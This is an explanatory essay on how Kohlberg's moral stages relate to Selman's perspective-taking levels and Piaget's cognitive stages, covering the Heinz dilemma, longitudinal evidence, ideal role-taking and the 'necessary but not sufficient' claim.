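# How Kohlberg's moral stages depend on perspective-taking and on Piaget's cognitive stages

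## What did Piaget and Kohlberg mean by a stage?

Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) was an American psychologist who held that moral reasoning develops through a fixed series of six stages. He built on the work of Jean Piaget (1896–1980), a Swiss psychologist who had described how logical thinking develops between birth and adolescence. Kohlberg first set out his theory in his 1958 doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. Its stages classify the reasons people give for a moral judgment. He also claimed that each moral stage depends on a way of seeing the social world, which in turn depends on a stage of logical thinking of the kind Piaget described. Both men used the word "stage" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, and Piaget declined to apply it in the strict sense to morality.

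### Piaget's four cognitive stages

Piaget paid more attention to how children reason than to how much they know. Kohlberg (1971) observed in *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* that children ask the great philosophical questions, about time, cause, life and death. But they answer them so differently from adults that Piaget called the difference qualitative. He divided the development of thinking into four cognitive stages.

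In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants think by sensing and acting. Their main achievement is learning that an object still exists when they can no longer perceive it. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children use words and images to stand for things, but they tend to reason from their own viewpoint and from how things look. The concrete operational stage begins at about seven, and the formal operational stage at about eleven or twelve. Kohlberg's theory depends most on these last two stages.

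For Piaget, an operation is an action that a person can both perform and undo in thought. The usual test for concrete operations is the conservation of liquid. An experimenter fills two identical glasses to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours one into a taller, narrower glass and asks whether the amounts are still the same. A preoperational child will usually say that the tall glass has more, because the water stands higher. A child who has reached concrete operations says that the amount is the same and can explain that the water could be poured back, or that the new glass is taller but also thinner. Time's *Jean Piaget*, a magazine profile, describes this as a deduction, which seems right because the child doesn't need to measure anything. Macmillan's *Piaget's Stages of Cognitive Development*, a textbook table, gives reversibility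 as the mark of the stage.

Concrete operations apply to actual objects and events, and they are not enough to solve the pendulum problem. Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, his long-time collaborator in Geneva, gave children and adolescents a string of adjustable length and a set of weights, and asked them to find out what determines how fast the pendulum swings. The length of the string, the weight, the height of release and the force of the push all look plausible, but only the length matters, so the subject has to isolate it and rule out the rest.

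A child who compares a heavy weight on a long string with a light weight on a short one will see that the pendulums swing at different speeds, but can't tell whether weight or length caused the difference. The solution is to change one of the four factors at a time while holding the other three constant. With two settings for each factor there are sixteen possible arrangements, and a person who sees each trial as one of those sixteen can pick the few comparisons that settle the question. Formal operations are systematic reasoning of this kind, about possibilities and hypotheses. Children under twelve usually experiment unsystematically and reach wrong conclusions, according to Macmillan's *Inhelder and Piaget's pendulum problem*.

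There is reason to doubt the ages, especially the later ones. Shayer (1976) studied how Piaget's levels are distributed among schoolchildren and found that only about one-fifth of those in early adolescence showed formal operational thought. Some children begin to show formal operations at eleven or twelve, but age is a poor guide to what a given teenager can do. Any theory in which moral development requires formal operations has the same problem.

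### What makes a sequence a stage sequence

Piaget used the term "stage" only for a sequence that meets several conditions at once. Vocabulary and height, for example, grow with age but do not form stages. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, lists the conditions that Kohlberg adopted.

Piaget and Kohlberg held that people go through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, though they may move at different speeds and stop at any stage. Each stage also differs in kind from the ones before and after it. A child who fails the conservation task, for example, is judging by appearances, and more practice at that does not produce the reversible reasoning that replaces it.

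A stage is also an organised whole, a general pattern of thought that should show up across many problems. If a child's reasoning seemed reversible only with water, we would say the child had learned something about water rather than reached a new stage. Later stages also absorb earlier ones. An adolescent who solves the pendulum problem still reasons about actual strings and weights, but now uses observations of them as evidence for or against a hypothesis. Crain adds the condition that the sequence be the same in every culture.

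These conditions make a stage theory easier to refute than a loose description of growing up. A child counts against the theory if they skip a stage, slide back to an earlier one, or reason about promises quite differently from how they reason about theft.

### Piaget's two moralities

Kohlberg started from Piaget's 1932 book, *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, in which Piaget studied how children judge rather than how they behave. Piaget and his collaborators questioned many children from schools in Geneva and Neuchâtel. He watched children play marbles and asked them about the rules. He also told them pairs of short stories, and Macmillan's *Moral Judgment*, a textbook chapter, reprints the best-known pair. In the first story, John is called to dinner, pushes open a door and knocks over a tray that he could not have known was behind it, breaking fifteen cups. In the second, Henry climbs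 on a chair to get some jam while his mother is out, and breaks one cup. Piaget asked the children which boy was naughtier and why.

Younger children typically choose John because he broke more, while older children choose Henry because of what he was trying to do. The Macmillan chapter puts this change at about age six, but Crain puts it at ten or eleven.

Piaget thought the younger children answered this way because they take rules to be part of the world, like regularities of nature. He found that up to the age of seven or eight, a child may believe the sun stays away at night because it is not allowed out. If rules are like that, all that matters is whether somebody broke one, just as a person who trips will fall whether or not he was careless. Even an honest mistake then counts as a lie. Piaget called this attitude moral realism. He thought adults reinforce it by giving commands whose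 reasons a small child cannot see.

This produces the first of Piaget's two moralities, a morality of constraint. The child's respect for the adult is one-sided, and doing right means obeying. The second morality grows out of cooperation between equals. Children who have to agree on the rules of marbles cannot settle a dispute by rank, so they must keep comparing their own point of view with other people's, and so come to care about intentions. Respect becomes mutual, and children judge fairness by reciprocity, the balancing of one person's claims or acts against another's, instead of by obedience.

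Children's understanding of reciprocity then changes. Six- and seven-year-olds told Piaget that hitting back is naughty, though they did it all the time. By ten, children regarded it as just. But one boy preferred forgiveness because "there is no end" to revenge. He was still thinking about balance, but he had moved from returning the blow to asking what conduct both sides could keep up indefinitely. Piaget saw this shift as the route from crude equality to treating others as one would want to be treated.

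Piaget wrote that the processes behind the two moralities follow one another "without, however, constituting definite stages", although both Crain and the Macmillan chapter read his account as a theory of two stages. He distinguished three periods in the sense of justice: deference to authority until age seven or eight, strict equality until about eleven, and after that an equity that allows for each person's circumstances. He presented these periods, too, only as phases in "certain limited processes".

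Piaget's own observations support this caution. Twelve-month-old infants hand their toys to other children. Small children who defer to adults on nearly everything still find it unjust when an adult punishes someone for something nobody did. Piaget also thought that a great many adults equate justice with whatever rules have been laid down. If both moralities can exist in the same person at almost any age, neither looks much like an organised whole that replaces the one before.

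### Kohlberg's dilemmas

Kohlberg claimed that moral thinking develops in true stages, which Piaget had held back from claiming. Crain suggests one motive. The moral changes Piaget found were complete by about twelve, when formal operations are just beginning. Since formal operations keep developing until at least sixteen, moral thinking might be expected to keep developing too. So for his dissertation Kohlberg interviewed boys of ten, thirteen and sixteen from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Crain puts the core sample at 72, Kohlberg wrote of 75 in 1971, and Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, give 84. Kohlberg later added younger children, delinquents, girls, and children from other countries.

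Kohlberg presented people with a series of invented conflicts, a method later standardized as the Moral Judgment Interview. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half of that. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done it.

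The interview is scored on the reason for an answer, not on the yes or no. The interviewer tries to draw that reason out by asking whether Heinz had a right to the drug, whether he was violating the druggist's rights, whether a husband has a duty to steal for his wife if he has no other way, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg sorted the answers by kind of reasoning and had other scorers rate a sample independently. Crain reports that their agreement was high.

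Two people can reach the same verdict from different stages. A young child may say that Heinz was wrong to steal because it is against the law, and add only that thieves go to jail. An adult may give the same verdict and the same reason, but go on to explain what would happen to a society in which everyone broke laws for good reasons. Kohlberg put the child at Stage 1 and the adult at Stage 4. People at the same stage can also reach opposite verdicts. A child who thinks Heinz may take the drug because it is nothing big and "he won't get punished" is still at Stage 1, because the argument still depends entirely on punishment.

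Kohlberg found the same separation of reasoning from content when he used his method abroad. He asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife, and many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people of Taiwan, funerals mattered less, and boys said he should steal the food because he needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg scored both answers at Stage 2. They reflect different local circumstances, but both value the wife's life by its usefulness to her husband.

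### The six moral stages

Kohlberg's six stages fall into three levels, with two stages in each. At the preconventional level, a person treats rules as external, backed by power or useful for getting what they want. At the conventional level, the person speaks as a member of a family, group or nation and values the group's expectations for their own sake. At the postconventional level, the person appeals to principles that would hold regardless of what the group's authority supports. The table follows Kohlberg's definitions, and the answers about Heinz paraphrase examples in Crain.

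| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | An answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Punishment and obedience | Obeying those in power and escaping punishment | Wrong: you get punished for stealing |
| Preconventional | 2. Instrumental exchange | Serving one's own needs, and trading favours where that helps | Right: she might return the favour some day |
| Conventional | 3. Good interpersonal relations | Having good motives and living up to what others expect | Right: he was a good man who wanted to save someone he loved |
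| Conventional | 4. Law and order | Doing one's duty and maintaining the social order | Wrong: if everyone did this there would be chaos |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract | Respecting basic rights, and rules that people have freely agreed on | Right: life comes before property, though the judge should still punish him lightly |
| Postconventional | 6. Universal ethical principles | Following principles of justice that apply to everyone alike | Right: even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

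Kohlberg later stopped scoring Stage 6, because he and his colleagues were not finding people who reasoned that way consistently.

Kohlberg illustrated movement through the stages with a boy called Tommy, whom he questioned at three ages about the value of life. At ten, Tommy thought it better to save many unimportant people than one important one, because together they own a lot more furniture. At thirteen, asked whether a doctor should end the life of a woman in fatal pain, he said that her husband would not want it, since a new wife is "not really the same". At sixteen, he answered that an animal does not have the relationship to a family that a human being has. Kohlberg scored these answers at Stages 1, 2 and 3. The move from Stage 1 to Stage 2 is fairly clear, but the move to Stage 3 depends on interpreting the answer at thirteen as being about the wife's usefulness to her husband and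 the answer at sixteen as being about affection, and another scorer might have hesitated.

### Whether the moral stages meet the conditions

Kohlberg claimed in 1971 that "'True' stages come one at a time and always in the same order." The evidence at that point was mixed. Much of it came from comparing children of different ages, which cannot show that any one child passed through the stages in order. In the first two studies to follow the same teenagers over several years, some seemed to have skipped a stage and some had gone backwards.

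Kohlberg responded by rewriting the scoring manual, which he already thought relied too much on the content of answers. The revision also changed some of the stage definitions. Adjusting the scoring can make almost any sequence look orderly, but the study's design partly addressed this problem. According to Crain, Kohlberg's group developed the new manual using seven boys from the original sample, then tested it on 51 others whom they had interviewed repeatedly over twenty years. They found no skipping, and signs of regression in about 6 percent. Other longitudinal studies gave similar results, with regression as high as 15 percent in some, so the evidence supports the fixed order fairly well.

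The new scoring also made the higher stages harder to reach. Stage 4 had been dominant by age sixteen under the old manual, but under the new one it did not become dominant until the men were in their twenties and thirties, and Stage 5 was never common.

There is weaker evidence that a stage is an organised whole. In 1971 Kohlberg estimated that about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage, whatever the dilemma. With the revised scoring, the figure was about two-thirds across nine dilemmas. Crain calls this a fair degree of consistency, and some of the remaining third will come from people who are between two stages. But that is still a lot of inconsistency if a stage is supposed to be a single structure of thought, and the Macmillan chapter reports that children and adults often reason at different levels on the same occasion.

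In Crain's account, the best evidence that later stages absorb earlier ones comes from James Rest, who gave adolescents arguments written at different stages. They understood the arguments below their own stage but disliked them, and they preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Kohlberg needed a result like this because he denied that genes determine the sequence or that adults teach it step by step. He thought people move up when an objection or a disagreement exposes a problem that their present way of reasoning cannot handle but the next stage can. For example, a Stage 4 thinker who hears that Nazi Germany was well organised faces a problem that Stage 4 reasoning cannot solve.

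The sequence also seems to hold across cultures, up to a point. Snarey and Samuelson conclude from reviews of the research that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups, and that principled reasoning appears to some degree in complex societies with elaborate systems of education. In isolated villages, though, researchers rarely found an adult beyond Stage 3. Kohlberg argued that norms of care and empathy work well enough among people who meet face to face, so villagers seldom have a reason to think past them. His critics suspected that the upper stages describe a Western, rather intellectual idea of morality. Either explanation could be true of the villages, but the claim that the stages are universal is much better supported for the first four than for the last two.

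## What is a social perspective, and how does it change from stage to stage?

Village adults rarely reason past Stage 3, and Kohlberg's explanation was that they deal mostly with people they know. This reflects a more general idea that the viewpoints a person can consider, and how well they can relate them to one another, limit what they can judge to be fair. Psychologists call this ability social perspective-taking, or role-taking. The term "role-taking" comes from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who used it for how people anticipate what someone else will do and adjust their own actions to fit. Kohlberg thought every social institution depends on role-taking, because a child can't take part in a family or a school without some idea of what the others there expect.

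### Selman's levels

Robert Selman, an American psychologist who worked with Kohlberg, studied how this ability develops. He told children stories whose characters know or want different things, then asked what each character would think. The best-known story is about Holly, an eight-year-old who loves climbing trees. She falls out of a tree without getting hurt, and her father makes her promise to stop climbing. Later she meets a boy whose kitten is stuck in a tree and may fall at any moment. Holly is the only one of her friends who climbs well enough to reach it.

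Selman sorted the answers into five levels, with rough ages for each. At Level 0, from about three to six, children say that Holly will rescue the kitten and that her father won't mind, because he likes kittens. That detail isn't in the story. The child likes kittens and assumes that the father does too. Piaget called this thinking egocentric, meaning that the child can't see another viewpoint, not that the child is selfish.

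At Level 1, from about ages six to eight, children know that two people can see a situation differently, but they think this happens only because one knows something the other doesn't. They say that Holly's father would be angry if he didn't know why she climbed the tree, and that once he knew, he would see she had a good reason. They don't consider that he might know about the kitten and still be angry because he cares more about his daughter's safety.

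Children at Level 2, from about eight to ten, do understand this. They also realise that other people are thinking about them, which is why Selman called the level self-reflective. When asked whether Holly will climb, they typically say yes, because she knows her father will understand. But when asked whether the father would want her to climb, they say no, because he worries about her. Each answer makes sense, but the child considers the two viewpoints in turn rather than together.

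At Level 3, from about age ten to twelve, children can describe the situation as a neutral third person would. They say that Holly wanted to save the kitten but knew she wasn't supposed to climb, and that her father knew what he had told her but couldn't have known about the kitten. At Level 4, from about age twelve onwards, adolescents also consider the society that both people belong to. They may say that Holly doesn't deserve punishment, because her father should understand that people need to treat animals humanely, a standard they expect him to share.

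*Character and Ethics* (Shawver, 1979), a doctoral thesis on Kohlberg, uses another of Selman's stories to show how children come to understand intentions. A boy who has lost his puppy says it is the only one he will ever want, and children are asked whether a friend should buy him another. The youngest say yes, because they like puppies themselves. Somewhat older children see that the boy might not want another puppy, but they expect that he would then hate the friend for giving it. Next, children imagine how they would feel in his place and realise that he might want a puppy even though he says he doesn't. After that, they see that he could dislike the present and still recognise that his friend meant well.

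The order of the levels has held up well. In a five-year study of 41 boys, 40 moved through them as Selman had described, and none skipped a level.

### The false-belief task

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced a much simpler test, the false-belief task. In a common version, a child watches one character put a marble in a basket and leave the room. A second character moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where the first character will look for it. A child who says "the box" has assumed that the character knows what the child knows. Children usually answer correctly from about age four. The task has become a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people.

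A child who passes the false-belief task has apparently grasped the main idea of Selman's Level 1, that people with different information think different things. But Selman put Level 1 at six or later. The difference in methods probably explains part of the gap, since a child may understand more than they can explain. The false-belief task only requires the child to name or point to a place, while Selman's children had to follow a story about a conflict and explain how a parent would react.

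Passing the task also doesn't show that a child can understand the many moral conflicts in which people agree on the facts but want different things. The character who looks in the basket is wrong about where the marble is, and would agree with everyone else if someone told her. Heinz and the druggist already agree about the illness, the drug and the price. To understand their quarrel, a child needs something closer to Level 2.

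Newman (1986), by contrast, argued in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking* that people ordinarily assume that others share what they know, and need to think about separate minds only when this assumption causes trouble, as in a misunderstanding or a deception. If he was right, a five-year-old who assumes that Holly's father likes kittens may be relying on a habit that adults have too, and may still have to learn when to drop it.

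### Kohlberg's sociomoral perspectives

Selman described how people understand one another, while Kohlberg wanted to describe the standpoint from which someone judges what is right, which he called a sociomoral perspective. His fullest statement of it is in a 1976 chapter, "Moral Stages and Moralization", and Shawver reprints the chapter's table of the six stages. The idea came fairly late, as Shawver points out that Kohlberg's 1968 stage definitions did not yet separate social perspective from moral judgment.

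Each of the three moral levels has its own broad perspective. At the preconventional level people judge as concrete individuals, and at the conventional level they judge as members of a group or society. At the postconventional level they take what Kohlberg called a prior-to-society perspective, asking what rights and rules a rational person would insist on before agreeing to join any society. "Prior" refers to the order of the argument, since nobody has actually been in that position.

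The table below summarizes Kohlberg's descriptions of the more specific perspective at each stage. The last column lists what a person at that stage still cannot do, and is partly inferred from the next stage.

| Stage | The standpoint from which the person judges | What the person cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own, which they confuse with that of authority | Recognise that other people's interests differ from theirs |
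| 2 | One individual among others, all with interests that conflict | Find a standpoint that both sides could share |
| 3 | A partner in relationships, with shared feelings and expectations | Consider the social system as a whole |
| 4 | The system that defines everyone's roles and rules | Judge the system itself from outside |
| 5 | A rational individual with rights that come before any society | Easily reconcile the moral and legal points of view when they conflict |
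| 6 | Any rational person who sees that people are ends in themselves | Nothing further, in Kohlberg's scheme |

At Stage 2, a child can point out that Heinz might think it right to take the drug while the druggist would not. But recognizing both views doesn't give the child a way to decide between them. One boy in Crain considered the choice from Heinz's side but not from the wife's. He said that Heinz might steal the drug if he wanted his wife to live, but didn't have to if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking.

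Kohlberg came across the same reasoning at home. His six-year-old son told him that fear of the police keeps people from stealing. Kohlberg answered that he and most people thought stealing was wrong, and wouldn't want others to take things from them. "I just don't see it," the boy said. He presumably knew that he would dislike being robbed, but he couldn't see why that gave him a reason to leave other people's things alone.

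A person at Stage 3 does see this. Snarey and Samuelson describe the change as combining individuals' separate viewpoints into a third-person perspective, which makes trust and loyalty possible. Don, a thirteen-year-old in Crain's example, says that the druggist was unfair, that Heinz loved his wife, and that the judge would "look at all sides" and see that the price was too high. Don assumes that anyone who looked at all sides would agree with him. This is reasonable within a family or a group of friends. Nucci (2024), in *Lawrence Kohlberg*, a web page for teachers, identifies the Stage 3 perspective with the family and the local community.

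It works less well among strangers, who may each be sure of their own good motives. The Stage 4 worry about chaos applies to that case, and a Stage 5 thinker also asks whether the system deserves support. Snarey and Samuelson call the Stage 4 perspective society-maintaining and the Stage 5 perspective society-creating.

People's words don't reliably show which of these perspectives they hold. Crain notes that people at Stage 4 often speak of a right to life, much as people at Stage 5 do. But at Stage 4 the right depends on the authority of a society or a religion. People at Stage 4 would presumably put property above life if their group did.

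Selman's levels closely match Kohlberg's early stages, and Kohlberg tied both sequences to Piaget's cognitive stages. Shawver finds one mismatch at Stage 1, where Kohlberg includes both children who don't realise that other viewpoints exist and children who realise it but can't relate those viewpoints to their own. Selman separated the two groups and placed the first before moral reasoning begins.

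The two schemes did not develop independently, which makes their match less impressive. Rodriguez (1992), in a dissertation that extends the perspective-taking stages to adult life, writes that Kohlberg's arguments underlie much of what Selman proposed. If the same reasoning shaped both sequences, their descriptions were likely to match whether or not the stages correspond in children.

### Whose viewpoint Tommy and Richard include

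Kohlberg's 1971 examples show more clearly how the perspectives differ in practice. Besides Tommy, Kohlberg followed a boy named Richard from age thirteen to twenty-four. He asked both boys about the doctor and the woman in fatal pain who asks to die. At the time, he scored their answers by how they valued life, so looking for the 1976 perspectives in them means applying later ideas to older material.

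At ten, when Tommy compared lives by how much furniture people owned, he considered nobody's viewpoint, not even that of the people who might die. At thirteen he set the woman's relief from pain against her husband's loss, and left these as two opposed interests. At sixteen he still thought that death might be best for her, and he still considered two viewpoints, but he now connected them through the family's attachment. Kohlberg pointed out that this reasoning was still incomplete, because it would give no claim to life to a woman who had no husband or whose husband didn't love her.

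At thirteen, Richard said that whether to end the patient's life was "really up to her", and compared her with animals that people put out of their pain. Kohlberg scored this as a mixture of Stages 2 and 3. At sixteen Richard was less sure, but said that mercy killing was in one way murder, because God gives life to everyone and people have no right to decide who should die. Kohlberg scored this at Stage 4, since Richard now valued life for its place in a religious order that applied to everybody. He added that Richard would presumably kill if God told him to, as God told Abraham. Richard's new reasoning would protect the unloved woman whom Tommy's reasoning left out, but it didn't mention the patient's own wishes, which had settled the matter for him at thirteen. Evidently a higher stage doesn't guarantee that a person will pay more attention to the individual concerned.

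At twenty, Richard again raised the woman's choice, this time as a right. He mentioned the hardship for the patient and her family, then said that each person has "a world of which you are the center", and that in this sense everyone is equal. Kohlberg scored this answer at Stage 5. It shows the clearest perspective-taking in either boy's answers, because Richard treated his own viewpoint as one of many of the same kind.

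His last answer, at twenty-four, is harder to place. Richard said that a human life comes before any other moral or legal value, "whether or not it is valued by a particular individual". Kohlberg took this as Stage 6 because the value of life no longer depended on anyone's affection or authority. But the patient is also a particular individual, and she has asked to die. Richard did not say whether her wishes still counted. He might have if the interviewer had pressed him, but his answer doesn't look like a broader perspective than the one he had at twenty. This is consistent with Kohlberg's later conclusion that his interviews could not distinguish Stage 6 from Stage 5.

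### Ideal role-taking

Kohlberg thought that a person at Stage 6 would believe that everyone's life has value and would also have a method for deciding between people whose claims conflict. He called this method ideal role-taking, or "moral musical chairs", because it requires everyone involved to change places in imagination. The person takes each position in turn and considers what they would claim from there. They then ask whether they could stand by that claim if they did not know which position would be theirs. If they could, the claim is fair. This second step uses the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of the veil of ignorance.

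Crain explains how this applies to Heinz, his wife and the druggist. The druggist claims the right to keep his drug until someone pays his price. If he had to change places with the wife, he would die because of that claim, so he can't stand by it without knowing who he will be. The wife claims the drug because she will die without it. If she changed places with the druggist, she would lose a small dose made from $200 worth of radium. She would be annoyed, but she could accept that much more easily than losing her life, so she can still stand by her claim.

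Heinz claims that he is morally allowed to break into the shop. If he were the druggist, he would suffer the burglary, and if he were his wife, he would survive because of it, so he too can stand by his claim. All three should therefore agree that Heinz ought to save his wife.

A person at Stage 3 also takes other people's perspectives, but tends to take the perspective of whoever they sympathize with. Don had little sympathy for the druggist because he thought the druggist was unfair. In ideal role-taking, the druggist's character makes no difference. His claim is considered in the same way as everyone else's, and it loses because he has less at stake. Heinz's love for his wife makes no difference either, since a stranger in her position would have just as strong a claim.

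The method's result depends on whose perspectives people consider. If druggists would stop looking for cures once people could take their drugs without paying, future patients also have something at stake, and the answer becomes less obvious. Crain mentions that everyone must also receive full and equal respect. If the three of them valued the wife's life less than the others', they could not reach a just solution. Changing places can show a person what equal respect requires in a particular case, but someone who doesn't already accept that the others count equally has little reason to try it.

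### Knowing what others think and judging what they are owed

This is also why Kohlberg treated perspective-taking as distinct from moral judgment. Selman, as quoted by Shawver, said that role-taking is about how and why people do think and act toward each other, while moral judgment is about how they should. A person can know exactly what someone else wants and give it no weight. A swindler, for example, has to be good at working out what his victims believe.

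Selman's evidence included a study of young adult delinquents. In ordinary groups, people's perspective-taking was usually level with their moral reasoning or one stage ahead of it. Many of the delinquents had perspective-taking two or more stages ahead of their moral reasoning. Selman concluded that they had a fairly mature idea of how the social world works but an immature idea of how it ought to work. Results from one unusual group can't settle whether perspective-taking always comes first.

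Similarly, an abstract of one of Kohlberg's papers on social and cognitive development describes the moral stages as having their own logic, based on empathy and justice. Someone who understands what the druggist and the wife each want still needs an idea of justice to decide between them.

Shawver rejected this division. He thought learning to take other people into account was itself moral development, and that Kohlberg had mistaken one kind of morality, based on justice, for the whole of it. In his view, the delinquents may have had a morality that Kohlberg's interview was not designed to detect, such as a consistent egoism. He also suspected the stages of perspective-taking might be universal even if the stages of justice were not.

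Shawver was right that perspective-taking is hard to separate from moral judgment in practice. The adolescents who said that Holly's father *should* understand about the kitten were making a moral judgment, and Selman scored it as perspective-taking. But Shawver also accepted that people with a fully developed social perspective can hold anything from egoism to altruism. If so, researchers can't infer how someone will treat other people's claims from how well that person understands them, and have to measure the two separately.

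## How do the moral stages line up with Piaget's cognitive stages?

Kohlberg thought that people's logical thinking limits how well they can relate viewpoints to one another and how they can judge what is right. Evergreen State College's *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning* quotes his 1976 chapter, where he wrote that a person's logical stage "puts a certain ceiling on the moral stage he can attain".

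In the same chapter, Kohlberg proposed that people reach Stage 4 in three steps. They first become able to think of a set of connected variables as a system. They then come to see other people as understanding one another through their places in a social system. The last step is to judge what is fair by asking what keeps the whole society in order.

### The correspondence

The table below shows the three sequences side by side. The 1976 chapter gives only broad bands. The finer division of formal operations comes from the later version of the theory in *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1987), the scoring manual by Anne Colby and Kohlberg. The middle column uses Selman's levels for the stages they cover.

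| Cognitive stage | Perspective | Moral stage | Source of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoperational, or early concrete operations | Level 1: people see things differently because they know different things | 1 | Versions differ. The later one asks only for preoperational thought |
| Concrete operations | Level 2: each person can consider how the other sees them | 2 | 1976, kept in 1987 |
| Beginning formal operations | Level 3: a neutral third person's view | 3 | 1976 has "partial" formal operations for Stages 3 and 4 together; 1987 separates them |
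| Early basic formal operations | Level 4: the view of the society both people belong to | 4 | As for Stage 3 |
| Consolidated formal operations | Prior to society | 5 | 1976 has full formal operations for Stages 5 and 6; 1987 has the finer label |

The versions differ most on Stage 1. In *The Adolescent as a Philosopher* (1971), Kohlberg and the psychologist Carol Gilligan paired it with the first part of concrete operations, when children can sort things into consistent categories. Below it they put a Stage 0, at which the good is whatever the child wants. So a five-year-old who says that stealing is wrong because you get punished has reached Stage 1 in the later version but is probably too young for it in the 1971 version.

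Textbooks sometimes give a simpler alignment that conflicts with all of these. Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values* compares preconventional reasoning to preoperational thought, conventional reasoning to concrete operations, and postconventional reasoning to formal operations. It describes conventional children as trying to copy what parents, teachers and friends do, which an eight-year-old can manage. But Kohlberg's Stage 3 requires more than copying, and he held that a child with only concrete operations can't get past Stage 2. The textbook presents its pairs as similarities, and they would be wrong if read as the highest moral level a child can reach at each cognitive stage.

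### Why a fair exchange needs reversible thought

Piaget distinguished two ways of reversing something in thought, and children use both on the conservation task. A child who says that the water could be poured back is cancelling the change, which Piaget called inversion. A child who says that the new glass is taller but also thinner leaves the change in place and finds another that makes up for it, which Piaget called reciprocity.

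Reciprocity between people has the same form. Suppose one child lends another her bicycle and borrows his skates. Each loan makes up for the other without undoing it, and the child has to consider both at once to see that the arrangement is fair. A preoperational child might notice only that her bicycle is gone, just as she looks at the height of the water and ignores the width. This is why Kohlberg paired concrete operations with Stage 2, where Heinz should help his wife because she might return the favour. In a passage that Evergreen State College quotes, he described justice as a balance in social relations, comparable to the one Piaget had found in logic.

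Gerhard Minnameier, a German educational researcher, worked out the logic in more detail in *A New "Stairway to Moral Heaven"?* (2000), where he tried to derive a sequence of moral stages from Piaget's late theory of development. His sequence begins with a child who recognises that other people's wishes count as much as her own. He treats this equality as the moral counterpart of inversion. The child can look at a dispute from either side, but she can't combine the two views. If she tries to hold both at once, she contradicts herself, because from the other child's position she wants exactly what she doesn't want from her own.

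Children resolve the contradiction with a rule that favors neither side, such as taking turns or dividing things fifty-fifty. This is reciprocity, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whose wish is better.

It also has a limit. Minnameier imagines a child who gets a new toy and has friends round who all want to play with it. Equal turns would be an equal exchange. But the owner can play with the toy whenever he likes, and his friends have only the afternoon, so it might be fairer if he gave up his turn. A rule about equal turns doesn't work here because it doesn't account for what each child had to begin with.

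### Why the higher stages need formal operations

At Stage 2, what I owe you depends on what you have done for me or are likely to do. At Stage 3, it depends on how I would want to be treated if I were you. I am not you and may never be in your position, so I have to use a simple form of hypothetical thinking. This is the main reason for pairing Stage 3 with the beginnings of formal operations.

Kohlberg and Gilligan also gave a more technical reason. Piaget thought that children with concrete operations use inversion and reciprocity separately, and that formal operations join them in one system. His standard illustration was a balance scale. If somebody adds a weight to one arm, you can restore the balance by taking it off (inversion) or by moving the weight on the other arm further out (reciprocity). An adolescent with formal operations understands that these have the same effect and can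 work out one from the other.

The boy who told Piaget that there is "no end" to revenge seems to have done something similar, since he compared returning a blow with forgiving it.

Shayer found that most young adolescents do not yet show formal operations. If Stage 3 required fully developed formal thinking, most of the children in whom Piaget saw equity replace strict equality would be incapable of Stage 3. The pairing therefore depends on Stage 3 requiring only beginning formal operations. This makes it hard to test, because a researcher has to decide how much formal thinking counts as a beginning.

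Stage 4 needs more of it because the judgment concerns a whole society. To argue that there would be chaos if everyone stole for good reasons, a person has to generalize from Heinz's burglary to a common practice, then follow its effects on shopkeepers, customers, courts and the police. Each effect changes the others. Someone who could think about only one consequence at a time might still say "chaos", but couldn't explain how it would come about.

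To reason at Stage 5, a person has to treat the existing society as one possibility among others. This resembles the pendulum problem, where each trial is one of sixteen possible arrangements. A Stage 5 thinker sees the law that protects the druggist as one of many that people might have agreed on, and asks which of those laws people would have accepted freely.

The comparison is weaker here than at Stage 2, because a person can go through all the pendulum's arrangements but can't list all the possible societies. When Richard said at twenty that every person is the centre of their own world, he was reasoning in general terms, but it isn't clear that he needed to survey every possibility systematically to do it. Kohlberg had good reason to think that Stage 5 requires hypothetical reasoning, but less reason to think that it requires a later step in formal operations than Stage 4 does.

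### What "necessary but not sufficient" means

Kohlberg claimed that each cognitive stage is necessary but not sufficient for the moral stage paired with it. This means that everyone who reasons at a given moral stage has reached the matching cognitive stage, but some people reach the cognitive stage without reaching the moral one.

In the 1976 version, a person who has only concrete operations can't get past moral Stage 2, and a person with partial formal operations can't get past Stage 4. A person with full formal operations has no ceiling. The finer version adds a ceiling of Stage 3 for a person who is just beginning formal operations.

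This claim is different from saying that logical and moral development are correlated. The two measures can be strongly correlated even if a fair number of people have the combination the claim rules out. They can also be weakly correlated when nobody has it, if many people have reached a high cognitive stage but stayed at a low moral one. Kohlberg expected to find many such people. In 1976 he estimated that more than half of older adolescents and adults were capable of full formal reasoning, but that only about 10 percent of that group reasoned at Stage 5 or 6.

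A person needs the matching cognitive stage to reach a given stage of perspective-taking, and needs both to reach the matching moral stage. Reaching one doesn't guarantee reaching the next, so Selman's delinquents, who were better at perspective-taking than at moral reasoning, fit the theory. A group that was better at moral reasoning than at perspective-taking would be a serious problem for it.

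The ceiling also has to apply to all the moral reasoning a person understands, not only to her usual stage. Most people reason at more than one moral stage. If someone who usually reasons at Stage 2 gives even one Stage 3 answer that she fully understands, then on Kohlberg's view she must already have the beginnings of formal operations. So an interviewer has to check that she understands it. Rest's study showed that people can favour an argument without fully understanding it, so a child may well repeat a Stage 3 phrase that is beyond her.

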